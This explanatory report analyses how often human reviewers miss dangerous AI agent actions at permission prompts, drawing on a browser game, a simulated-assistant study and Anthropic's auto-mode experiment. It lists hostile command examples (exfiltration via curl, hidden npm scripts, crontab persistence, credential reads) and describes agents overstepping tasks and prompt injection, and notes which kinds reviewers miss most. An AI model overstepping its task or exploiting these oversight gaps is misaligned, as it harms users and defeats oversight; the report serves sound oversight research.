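# How well people detect risky actions by AI agents, and why some kinds are missed more than others

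## What does a person have to judge when an AI agent asks to act?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or clicking through a website, whereas a chatbot only replies with text. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes the usual design as a large language model joined to an action layer of tools, memory and outside services. The user states a goal in plain language, the model interprets it and picks the steps, and the action layer performs them. According to Passi and Singh, a user who hands a task to an agent also hands over discretion over how to do it.

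An agent may misread the goal, act on a false assumption, or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file (a "prompt injection"). Many products therefore let people stop the agent, but they miss some kinds of dangerous action far more often than others.

### Tools, commands and permission prompts

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The request might be to read a file, open a web page or run a command. Other software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. For coding agents, the most powerful tool is the shell, a program that controls a computer through typed commands. A single command can list the files in a folder, delete them, or send them to another computer.

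A permission prompt stops the agent until a person approves or denies one action. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to its documentation page *Choose a permission mode*.

What the person sees at that moment varies a good deal between products. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems as of April 2026, working from public documentation, and found some form of approval during the run in 15 of them. (They call it the most widely deployed mechanism, though their own table puts advance limits on what the agent can reach slightly ahead, at 16.) The displays they found run roughly from least to most informative:

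- a bare request to allow the action, as in ChatGPT Actions and the default setting of the general-purpose agent Manus
- the raw text of the command, as in Claude Code's prompts for shell commands
- the command plus a reason why it might be risky, as when Google's Gemini CLI seeks wider permissions
- a "diff" of the lines that a file edit adds and removes, or an abstract plan of the work, both of which the coding agent Devin offers
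- a summary that opens into further detail, as in GitHub Copilot's agent mode

The richer displays mostly come with the rarer kinds of approval. Wang and colleagues observe that most production prompts ask about a single command and show one line of raw command text. The most common choices are allow, deny, and some version of "always allow", which stops the agent from asking about the same action again.

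Wang and colleagues also wrote that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. Practice has changed since then, and current versions of Claude Code start terminal and code-editor sessions in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Some fixed rules still apply. Anthropic lists deletions of critical directories among the actions that no mode approves automatically, although users can turn off the prompt for these deletions in the mode that bypasses nearly every other check. Claude Code users therefore increasingly have to opt in to approving commands one at a time.

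### Four occasions for oversight

A person can catch a bad action at four points, and the permission prompt is the most visible. The agent waits for an answer, so the person can stop the action before it does harm. But prompts interrupt the person, and a request to reorganise one module of a program can trigger dozens of them.

A person can instead approve a plan. Devin, for example, submits a plan at the start and a bundle of finished code changes at the end, so the person makes two decisions rather than many. But a plan only describes what the agent intends to do. The agent chooses the exact commands later, and agents revise their plans when they run into errors.

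When watching live, a reviewer follows the agent's actions as they scroll past and can interrupt. The agent does not wait, so the reviewer has to understand each step before the agent has taken the next few.

The last occasion for judgment comes after the agent has acted, when a person checks its output and logs. The person is no longer under time pressure but has more to read. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a user retracing their steps would have had to read 7,230 words of raw log. Checking only the answer is quicker but can mislead. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent was supposed to average the movements of a group of fruit flies but used one fly to represent them all. Its figures still fell within the accepted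 tolerance, and the team found the shortcut only when they reconstructed the procedure.

When a person's check matters most depends on the kind of danger. A reviewer can fix a faulty analysis afterwards but can't take back a password that the agent has already sent outside the organization, so that kind of risk has to be caught before the agent acts.

### Five kinds of dangerous action

The examples here come from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a post on the software developer's blog scalex.dev, gives the results of more than 40,000 plays. The game sorts its threats into four groups, one of which combines data theft with hidden code. This report separates those two because they present a reviewer with different problems, which makes five kinds of threat.

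- An overtly destructive action deletes or breaks something, and its text or immediate result makes that plain. In `rm -rf /`, `rm` removes files, `-r` extends the removal to every folder inside, `-f` suppresses requests for confirmation, and `/` stands for the top of the file system. The command aims at everything on the machine.
- A covert change persists without producing any visible failure. Unix-like systems keep a table, the crontab, of commands to run at set times. An agent that adds a line to it can make a script run every night, long after the user has closed the session.
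- Exfiltration sends data to a place where it should not go. `curl` is an everyday program for moving data over the internet, and developers mostly use it to fetch things. With an upload option, the name of a file and an unknown address, it delivers the file to whoever controls that address.
- Hidden code execution runs code whose content does not appear in the command under review. `npm run analyze` tells npm, a standard tool for JavaScript projects, to look up the word "analyze" in a file called `package.json` and run whatever shell text it finds there. Usually that text produces a harmless report on the size of a program. In the game it also passed the report to `curl`, which posted it to an outside server.
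- A scope violation goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. `cat ~/.aws/credentials` prints the file in which Amazon's cloud tools keep a user's access keys. The owner might type it while setting up a cloud account. An agent whose job is to fix the layout of a web page has no reason to.

The kinds of risky action overlap. The game's version of `npm run analyze` runs hidden code that exfiltrates data, so it fits two categories. Reading the credentials file oversteps the task and is also a first step toward stealing the credentials, since a later command can send them elsewhere. The post that introduced the game, scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, classifies that command as credential exfiltration, while the same author's later statistics count it as a scope violation. The miss rate for any category therefore depends partly on how such commands are classified.

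The division is still useful because the reviewer needs different knowledge for each kind. To reject `rm -rf /`, they only need to know what the command means. To judge an upload, they need some idea of who owns the address and what the file contains. They have to read a second file to judge `npm run analyze`. For the credentials file, they have to remember the original task, and for the scheduled job, they have to consider something that will happen next week.

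### Noticing a danger and acting on it

A reviewer can fail at several points between when a dangerous command appears and when they decide to block it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the reviewer's work into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cue is available and the person detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention also requires that the person has the capacity to act, including authority, skill and willingness, and that a workable action exists in the circumstances.

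In the `npm run analyze` case, for example, the game printed the script's contents in the agent's history log, just above the prompt. A player still had to read the log, recognise that the end of the script was an upload, and then choose to press "deny" and hold up the work.

At a permission prompt, a person can stop an action with one keystroke. Someone watching the agent live may fully understand an upload but be too late to stop it. Passi and Singh point out the reverse problem, that a pause button doesn't help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done.

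Records of approvals and denials show only the last step of this sequence. Somebody who felt uneasy and approved anyway looks the same in the data as somebody who never read the command. Some other security research measures something closer to noticing. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, participants rated 40 emails on a four-point scale from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious", and a phishing email counted as detected even if it was rated only "possibly suspicious". A permission prompt has no middle answer, so detection rates from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable.

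### Hits, false alarms and the readiness to block

Psychologists analyse judgements of this type with signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied to the supervision of AI. For agents, the signal is a dangerous action. A reviewer scores a hit by blocking one and a miss by letting one through. Blocking a harmless action is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer blocks, the miss rate is 1 − H, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks. Prevalence is the share of reviewed actions that are dangerous. It was about 34% in the game, and scalex.dev concedes that it is far lower in daily work.

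A reviewer can have a low miss rate without being able to tell risky commands from safe ones. Someone who blocks every `rm` command will always catch `rm -rf /`, but will also block `rm -rf dist/`, which developers run routinely to delete a folder of build output that the next build will recreate. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to discriminate from the readiness to block. Suppose that every action arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Harmless actions scatter around a low average and dangerous ones around a higher average, both in a bell curve of the same width, and the reviewer blocks whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Two numbers then describe the reviewer, and Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, define them as follows:

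d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, and a value of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. It is negative for a reviewer who blocks on slight evidence and positive for one who needs a lot of evidence before blocking.

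Two invented reviewers show the difference. Each sees 1,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| z(F) | −0.84 | 0 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| Criterion c | 0 | −0.82 |
| Dangerous actions let through | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 196 of 980 | 490 of 980 |

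A and B distinguish risky actions from harmless ones about equally well, although their miss rates of 20% and 5% make B look much better. B avoids three more misses by blocking 294 more harmless actions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss would do, but a working developer probably wouldn't tolerate B for long.

The design of an interface can change c without changing d′ much. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with simulated AI help that was right 70% of the time. People who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there than people who had no help. Their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower, depending on the version of the design. The design had no significant overall effect on d′. Judging word themes is very different from judging shell commands, so we can infer little about permission prompts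 from the direction of the shift. But the experiment shows why fewer misses after a redesign are weak evidence of better discrimination unless someone has also counted the false alarms.

Kinds of danger are also hard to compare because each has its own miss rate but rarely its own false-alarm rate (F), since harmless commands don't usually belong to a kind. Pairs such as `rm -rf /` and `rm -rf dist/` are exceptions. If reviewers apply the same threshold to every command, a higher miss rate for one kind means they discriminate it less well. But if they are quicker to flag anything that begins with `rm`, part of the difference in miss rates comes from the difference in thresholds.

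The scoring also requires an agreed answer for each command, and some commands don't have one. For example, `cat ~/.zshrc` prints a user's shell settings, which is harmless if the file contains no secrets but exposes any access keys the developer stores there.

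## How often do people miss each kind of dangerous command?

The most detailed figures come from the browser game about approving a coding agent's commands. Its developer, writing as Wirbelwind (2026, *Continue?*), launched it in May 2026 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The results that scalex.dev published in August cover more than 40,000 runs and about 409,000 decisions to approve or deny a command. The developer calls it "just a game and not an academic study", so the figures should be read with that in mind.

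### The game and its results

A run lasts 60 seconds. The game shows one command at a time, with a short account of what the agent is doing. Players gain points for right answers and lose them for approving a threat or blocking a harmless command. The game also freezes for a couple of seconds after each mistake. The average run contains about ten commands, three or four of which are threats. The game has 37 threats in all, so any one player sees only a few of them.

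scalex.dev sorts the threats into four categories:

| Category in the game | Examples | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | `rm -rf /`, `chmod -R 777 /` | 11.7% |
| Persistent mutation | a planted crontab entry, hijacked git settings | 23.8% |
| Exfiltration or code execution | `curl` to an unknown address, typosquatted packages | 33.4% |
| Scope violations | `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, `cat ~/.kube/config` | 35.0% |

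`chmod -R 777 /` lets every user of a machine read, change and run every file on it. Git records successive versions of a project's code, and someone who controls its settings can interfere with later work. A typosquatted package is malicious software whose name differs by a letter or so from that of a popular package. `~/.kube/config` holds login details for the clusters of servers that a developer manages.

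"Persistent mutation" is what the previous section called a covert change. Players missed these about twice as often as destructive commands, and missed the threats in the bottom two rows about three times as often.

The average player missed one threat in three, but results varied widely. In 35.2% of cases the player caught every threat, and 7% of players approved every prompt and so missed every threat. For the average to be a third, the remaining 58% must have missed nearly half of the threats they saw.

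Many of the perfect scores were probably due partly to luck. Someone with about a two-in-three chance of catching each threat will catch three out of three about 29% of the time, and four out of four about 19% of the time. One player in the launch thread reported a perfect score on three threats, and another player reported one on eight. Other players got a perfect score by blocking nearly everything. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking at most one in five of the safe commands.

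The 7% of players who approved everything raise the miss rate in every row of the table by about the same number of percentage points, which matters most where the rate is lowest. If their runs contained as many threats as everyone else's, the other players missed only about 5% of the destructive commands, compared with 18% of the persistent changes, 28% of the exfiltration and code execution, and 30% of the scope violations. Excluding the 7% would then increase the ratio between the highest and lowest miss rates from about three to about six. This correction is rough because players who approve without reading may get through more commands or lose more time to penalties.

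### Harmless commands that players blocked

scalex.dev also gives false-alarm rates for three harmless commands that players often blocked:

- `npm config set registry https://npm.internal`, blocked 59% of the time, changes the server from which npm downloads packages. The agent explains that the company's onboarding documents call for an internal copy of the usual package store.
- `rm -rf dist/`, blocked 45% of the time, clears out old build output.
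- `kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)`, blocked 43% of the time, finds whatever is using network port 3000 and stops it. Developers do this when a crashed test server still occupies the port.

Pairing a category of threats with a harmless command that resembles it gives a rough estimate of sensitivity, d′.

| | Destructive commands against `rm -rf dist/` | Exfiltration or code execution against the registry command |
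|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.883 | 0.666 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| z(H) | 1.19 | 0.43 |
| z(F) | −0.13 | 0.23 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.3 | 0.2 |

A d′ of 0.2 is close to guessing. On these numbers, players blocked real exfiltration and code execution only slightly more often than they blocked a routine change of package server.

Both values probably understate players' general ability by a lot, because the false-alarm rates come from the harmless commands that players wrongly blocked most often. scalex.dev gives no rate for ordinary harmless commands, such as `git status`, which only lists changed files. If players blocked a more typical network command 10% of the time (an invented figure), d′ for exfiltration and code execution would be 1.7 rather than 0.2.

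The difference between the two columns is more informative than either value. It is about 1.1, of which 0.76 comes from the hit rates and the rest from the choice of harmless command. So if players had the same false-alarm rate for both kinds of command, whatever that rate was, they would still be better at recognising the destructive ones by 0.76. The difference would disappear only if players were much more willing to block anything that looks like a deletion than to block other commands. There is no sign of that in the three false-alarm rates, since players blocked the registry command more often than `rm -rf dist/`, but three commands are too few to settle it.

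The registry command is also a doubtful example of a harmless action. One player pointed out that companies normally set the package server by policy, so a project file that tells developers to use a different one is a warning sign. Wirbelwind replied that addresses ending in `.internal` shouldn't be reachable from the public internet, but accepted the general point and planned to move the command to the persistent mutations. The August results still list it as benign. If it is a threat, the 59% who blocked it were right and the other 41% missed it, a higher miss rate than the average for any of the four categories.

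Players also had reasons for blocking the other two. One blocked `rm` commands with relative paths because the game didn't show which folder the agent was in, and `dist/` refers to a different folder in every project. Another noted that the `kill` command could also stop a web browser with a page from that port open. These players had noticed that the prompt left out relevant information, but the game scored their decisions to block as errors.

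A better test would pair each threat with a harmless version of the same command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) does this for automated approvers. The request and the command are identical in both versions, but the tool that the command runs is dangerous in only one of them. Approvers that relied on the text blocked both versions. A human reviewer who sees only the command could not tell the two versions apart, however carefully they read, so their d′ would be zero.

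### How much the ranking can bear

The players chose to take part, and most of them presumably found the game through a programmers' forum or a colleague's link. They also knew they were looking for threats, so their absolute miss rates are a poor guide to how often developers miss threats at work. The comparison between categories is more reliable, because the same group faced all four kinds of threat under the same time limit, and a careless player would tend to miss more of every kind.

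Part of the gap may come from players who lacked the background for half the questions. One commenter complained that the game was unplayable for anyone who didn't know JavaScript, and another, who had never used a coding agent on a programming project, scored −187. Such players may well recognise `rm -rf /`, which is widely known outside JavaScript, but are unlikely to spot a misspelled package name. The gap might therefore be smaller among working JavaScript developers.

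A deeper problem is that the top category contains *obviously* destructive commands, which the developer chose partly because their danger is easy to see. A low miss rate is therefore partly built into the definition. Agents can also destroy things less obviously, for example by deleting a storage volume that the command identifies only by a string of digits, and the 11.7% figure doesn't measure how often people would miss that. The game does provide evidence that people miss harm much more often when it isn't plain from the command, and no plausible reclassification of a few commands would remove that difference.

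People sometimes approve even obviously dangerous commands while understanding what they do. One player who approved the deletion of an entire projects folder wrote afterwards that they knew what the command would do. In the rush, they mistakenly believed that the agent's description also mentioned the deletion, and they approved the command because the two seemed to match.

The difference between 33.4% for exfiltration or code execution and 35.0% for scope violations is much weaker evidence. scalex.dev publishes no confidence intervals, but players made roughly 139,000 decisions about threats, or several thousand per command, so chance variation between decisions is probably a smaller worry than which commands each category happens to include. An average category has only about nine commands, and miss rates for single commands differ by tens of percentage points. In a category of nine, replacing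 a command that players miss 30% of the time with one they miss 45% of the time raises the average by 1.7 points, which is more than the 1.6-point difference here.

How the commands are sorted matters just as much, and the Amazon credentials file has already moved from one category to another. The 33.4% miss rate for exfiltration also combines two quite different groups, since players missed the three `npm run` commands 52.5% of the time and the rest 28.4%. Without those three, exfiltration is closer to persistent mutation (23.8%) than to scope violations. The order of the three less obvious categories could easily change in another game with another author.

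Disagreement over the right answer probably raises the miss rate for scope violations in particular. For instance, the game treated `ls -la ~/Documents`, which lists the names of the files in a user's documents folder, as a threat. One player who approved it argued that names alone are not a security problem. Players also disagreed about `cat ~/.zshrc`, which 45.9% of them approved, but nobody in the thread defended `rm -rf /`. A player who approves an action they consider harmless hasn't overlooked anything, but still adds to the miss rate.

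The game also changed while people were playing it. At first, a player who denied everything received the title "Security-Conscious Engineer". After a complaint, Wirbelwind reduced the reward for this strategy and gave it a less flattering title, which changed the incentive to block and therefore the criterion, c. The developer also replaced at least one supposedly safe command after a player showed that it could pull in unexpected software. Some of these changes may predate the data, because the developer didn't start recording statistics until some time after launch. A few people also submitted invented scores directly to the game's server, including one that claimed 465 reviewed commands in one minute, but these would hardly change an average over 409,000 decisions.

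### A second experiment, with everyday tasks

Other studies of how people approve agent actions rarely separate results by type of action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers but does not break down the results by type of command. The survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers how closely they review seven types of action but did not measure what they catch.

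The nearest comparison involves people who don't work in software. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked US residents to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond those goals. One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a model let some actions through automatically and asked the participants about ten, including all seven that overstepped the task. (A third group wrote standing rules first, which changed the set of prompts that each person saw.)

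| Action beyond the task | Approved by those asked about every action | Approved by those asked about ten |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% |
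| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% |

All seven actions are scope violations, but they do different things. People were little or no better at stopping the destructive action, a permanent deletion, than at stopping the reading of private data. In the first group, exactly as many people approved the deletion as approved reading the bank records or the private messages. Across both groups, the approval rate was 36% for the deletion and 39% for the two kinds of private reading. People were best at stopping the public post, even though it reveals personal information, a kind of harm that players of the game often missed.

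The most likely explanation is the wording. Yan described every action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved, so participants could see that the timesheet would be gone for good and that the post would be public. In the game, anyone who knows a little shell can see what the destructive commands do, but the effect of an upload or a planted setting is harder to work out. If that is right, the destructive commands in the game stood out mainly because players could easily see the harm, and people are not especially vigilant about deletion itself.

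This result is tentative, partly because the groups are small. Twelve approvals out of 34 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 52%, so the true rates could differ substantially even where the percentages are equal. The stakes also differed. Losing an old timesheet is a minor nuisance, and people might well have been more alert to a command that would wipe their computer.

Unlike the game, Yan provides a false-alarm rate for all the legitimate actions. The people who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and only 5.9% of the required actions. That gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion of about +0.66, so they could distinguish the two fairly well but were reluctant to block. The game's d′ values are based on unusually troublesome commands, so this doesn't show that Yan's participants outperformed the game's players. They had no time limit but spent only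 about eight seconds on each action, compared with six in the game.

An approval in this study also doesn't always mean the person failed to notice the overreach. Nearly nine in ten people let the assistant phone the airport, which the task didn't call for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action lowers the share of overreach that the first group approved from 40.3% to 32.4%.

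## How far does detection fall when danger is rare and prompts are many?

Players of the browser game knew that some commands were threats, and about one in three was. In Yan's study, at least seven of every 18 requests went beyond the task. A developer at work, by contrast, may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears without warning.

### One dangerous command in a working session

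Anthropic tested people in conditions closer to ordinary work. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

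Of the 1,053 testers, 143 blocked the command, or 13.6%. In a sample of this size, chance variation amounts to about two percentage points either way. Anthropic also put the same commands to the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The classifier alone blocked 800 commands and the testers alone blocked six, which is enough to reconstruct the full table:

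| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A tester working alongside the classifier would have added very little. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Testers blocked only 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Perhaps the same features made a command hard for both to judge, or perhaps the commands that the classifier allowed looked less dangerous to everyone.

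Detection also fell as sessions went on. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The overall rate is much closer to the early rate, so most testers probably saw the dangerous command fairly early, and the average would have been lower if sessions had been longer. Some of the decline may come from differences between testers, since those who approve everything without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than careful ones. Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the dangerous command was random.

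Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% detection rate describes the group and not a typical person. Every tester may have had about a one-in-seven chance of catching the command, or one tester in seven may have read every prompt while the rest read none.

### Why the game's players caught so many more

The game's players caught about two thirds of the threats. They expected threats and met them often. The testers had a coding task to finish, and a tester who had already answered 50 prompts had seen at most one dangerous command in 51. Players were also penalized for their mistakes, whereas testers lost nothing by approving, and blocking might have delayed their work. A run of the game was also too short for players to get bored.

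The two experiments also used different people and different commands, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap each factor explains. The gap may be wider than the averages suggest. If the "clearly dangerous" commands resembled the game's obviously destructive ones, the testers' 14% should be compared with the players' 88%.

Radiology offers a cleaner comparison. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer remained about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read just those 100 cases, half of which had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in everyday work than in the later session. The images were the same, and radiologists take a missed cancer seriously, so neither difficult images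 nor low stakes can explain the result. The difference may still reflect the effects of routine work as well as rarity.

### Objections to the experiment

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. It decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and it built the classifier that did much better than the testers. It also benefits commercially when agents work longer without interruption. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more modest. It called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand, and reported that the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifier independently but didn't check the figure for human reviewers.

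The programmer Simon Willison, writing the day after Anthropic's announcement, accepted that people stop reading when they have to confirm every few steps. He was more skeptical of the company's claims about prompt injection and asked for independent confirmation of them. The chart he reproduced describes the participants as "paid developers", while the text of Anthropic's post calls them "paid professional testers". The difference matters because people who can't read shell commands fluently might approve a dangerous one because they don't understand it, rather than because they aren't paying attention.

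A more serious objection is that the environment was disposable, so a tester might have understood the command and approved it because there was nothing of value to lose. Some of the 86% who approved may have reasoned this way, and developers might be more careful on their own machines. But the environment was no more disposable after 50 prompts than at the start, so this doesn't easily explain why detection fell from 17% to 5%. The decline is therefore better evidence of fading attention than the overall rate is, unless it only reflects which testers got that far.

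Anthropic also gives no breakdown by type of command. Nor does it give the testers' false-alarm rate, so its figures don't show whether the testers got worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones or only became less willing to block commands. If they blocked 3% of harmless commands throughout, which is how often Claude Code's users reject permission prompts, their sensitivity (d′) would have fallen from about 0.9 early in a session to 0.2 later, and they would have almost lost the ability to tell the two apart. If their false-alarm rate instead fell from 3% to 0.5%, d′ would have stayed at about 0.9 and only their threshold for blocking would have changed.

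### What users approve, reject and switch off

Product data show that Claude Code users rarely reject commands. Anthropic reports that they approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post, although the two figures may cover different users and kinds of prompt. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who blocked only dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of them. At that rate, most of the 3% of commands that users reject would be harmless ones they disliked for some other reason. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they spotted a danger. The contrast does suggest that people engage more with plans than with commands, perhaps because plans come up less often and describe the work in ordinary language.

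Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. People may therefore keep approving actions out of habit or fatigue rather than growing trust in the agent.

Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses nearly all permission checks. And 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Many have also written rules that allow whole classes of commands in advance. So the miss rate at prompts understates how many risky actions people miss, since many sessions have hardly any prompts.

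Evidence from outside the company supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. Some users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports are not a random sample of agent use, so they show that bypassing review contributes to real problems, but not how often.

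### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions under manual approval and auto mode from May and June 2026. It began with sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and used only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model then graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database was an example of a 7. Among sessions under manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

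This comparison doesn't show that auto mode prevented the harm, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends reviewing the agent's actions manually when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Users who follow this advice use manual approval for their most dangerous work, so more serious harm would occur in that mode even if both modes were equally safe.

The flagging can also distort the result. Suppose that each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, the same rates Anthropic found. These counts are invented, but they show that the two modes can't be properly compared without knowing how often sessions in each were flagged. The data do show that serious, unrequested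 harm still happened in sessions that relied on manual approval.

### Why people miss rare targets

The best-studied explanation for low detection is that people miss rare things more often than common ones. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool in images of overlapping objects. According to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed the tool 7% of the time when half of the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only 1% did.

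Rarity mainly makes people more reluctant to say they have found something. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared performance when targets appeared in roughly half the trials and when they appeared in 30% or fewer. The criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while sensitivity showed no reliable change. These are standard deviations of the scores being compared, so they can't go directly into the formula for c. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects.

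Caruso and colleagues describe a model that has, besides the criterion, a second threshold for how long people search before they conclude that there is nothing to find. Both thresholds matter at a permission prompt, where a reviewer may see a suspicious address and decide that it is probably fine, or approve the command before reaching the address.

Feedback makes the shift larger. When targets are rare and people are told after each trial whether they were right, they mostly learn that "nothing there" was correct. In some related tasks without feedback, people instead start to count more borderline cases as targets. Permission prompts probably give unhelpful feedback. The work carries on after a user approves an upload of their passwords or a new scheduled job, just as it does after they approve a harmless command, so the mistake looks like a correct decision.

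Rarity has a similar effect on decisions about email. In a simulated clerical job, participants handled 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Accuracy fell sharply as attacks became rarer, and attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. This means that if developers make agents safer, or a filter removes most of their bad actions, people become more likely to miss the ones that remain.

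The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to do so, including pairing up searchers and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of the rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. Part of the problem may be that people answer out of habit before they have finished thinking. In some laboratory tasks, observers corrected their mistakes when they could change their last answer, but that option didn't eliminate the effect in searches of realistic luggage X-rays. A developer also often can't take back a command that has already run.

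### How cautious should a reviewer be?

Some of this reluctance is reasonable. Let p be the prevalence of dangerous actions, C_miss the cost of approving a dangerous one and C_FA the cost of blocking a harmless one. Suppose that the evidence in front of the reviewer is L times as likely to come from a dangerous action as from a harmless one. The odds that the action is dangerous are then L × p/(1 − p). Blocking costs less on average than approving when L exceeds

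β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [C_FA / C_miss]

In the bell-curve model from signal detection theory, the best criterion is c* = ln(β*) / d′. A reviewer should require more evidence before blocking an action when danger is rarer, and less when a miss would do more harm.

The table below applies this to a reviewer with a d′ of 1.7, about the same as that of the invented reviewers A and B, when one action in 1,000 is dangerous.

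| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | β* | c* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 100 | 2.7 | 3% | 0.02% |
| 100 times | 10 | 1.4 | 31% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 10,000 times | 0.1 | −1.4 | 99% | 69% |

If a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a fairly skilled reviewer who weighed the two correctly would still let through more than two thirds of the dangerous actions. If a false alarm wastes half a minute, a miss that is 100 times as bad is equivalent to losing less than an hour of work. Losing a production database is far worse than that, so a reviewer guarding one should block much more readily. This would cause many more false alarms, unless the reviewer got better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones.

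People may not adjust to the stakes as fully as the formula requires. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found in experiments that larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but that prevalence affected performance more than reward when the two conflicted.

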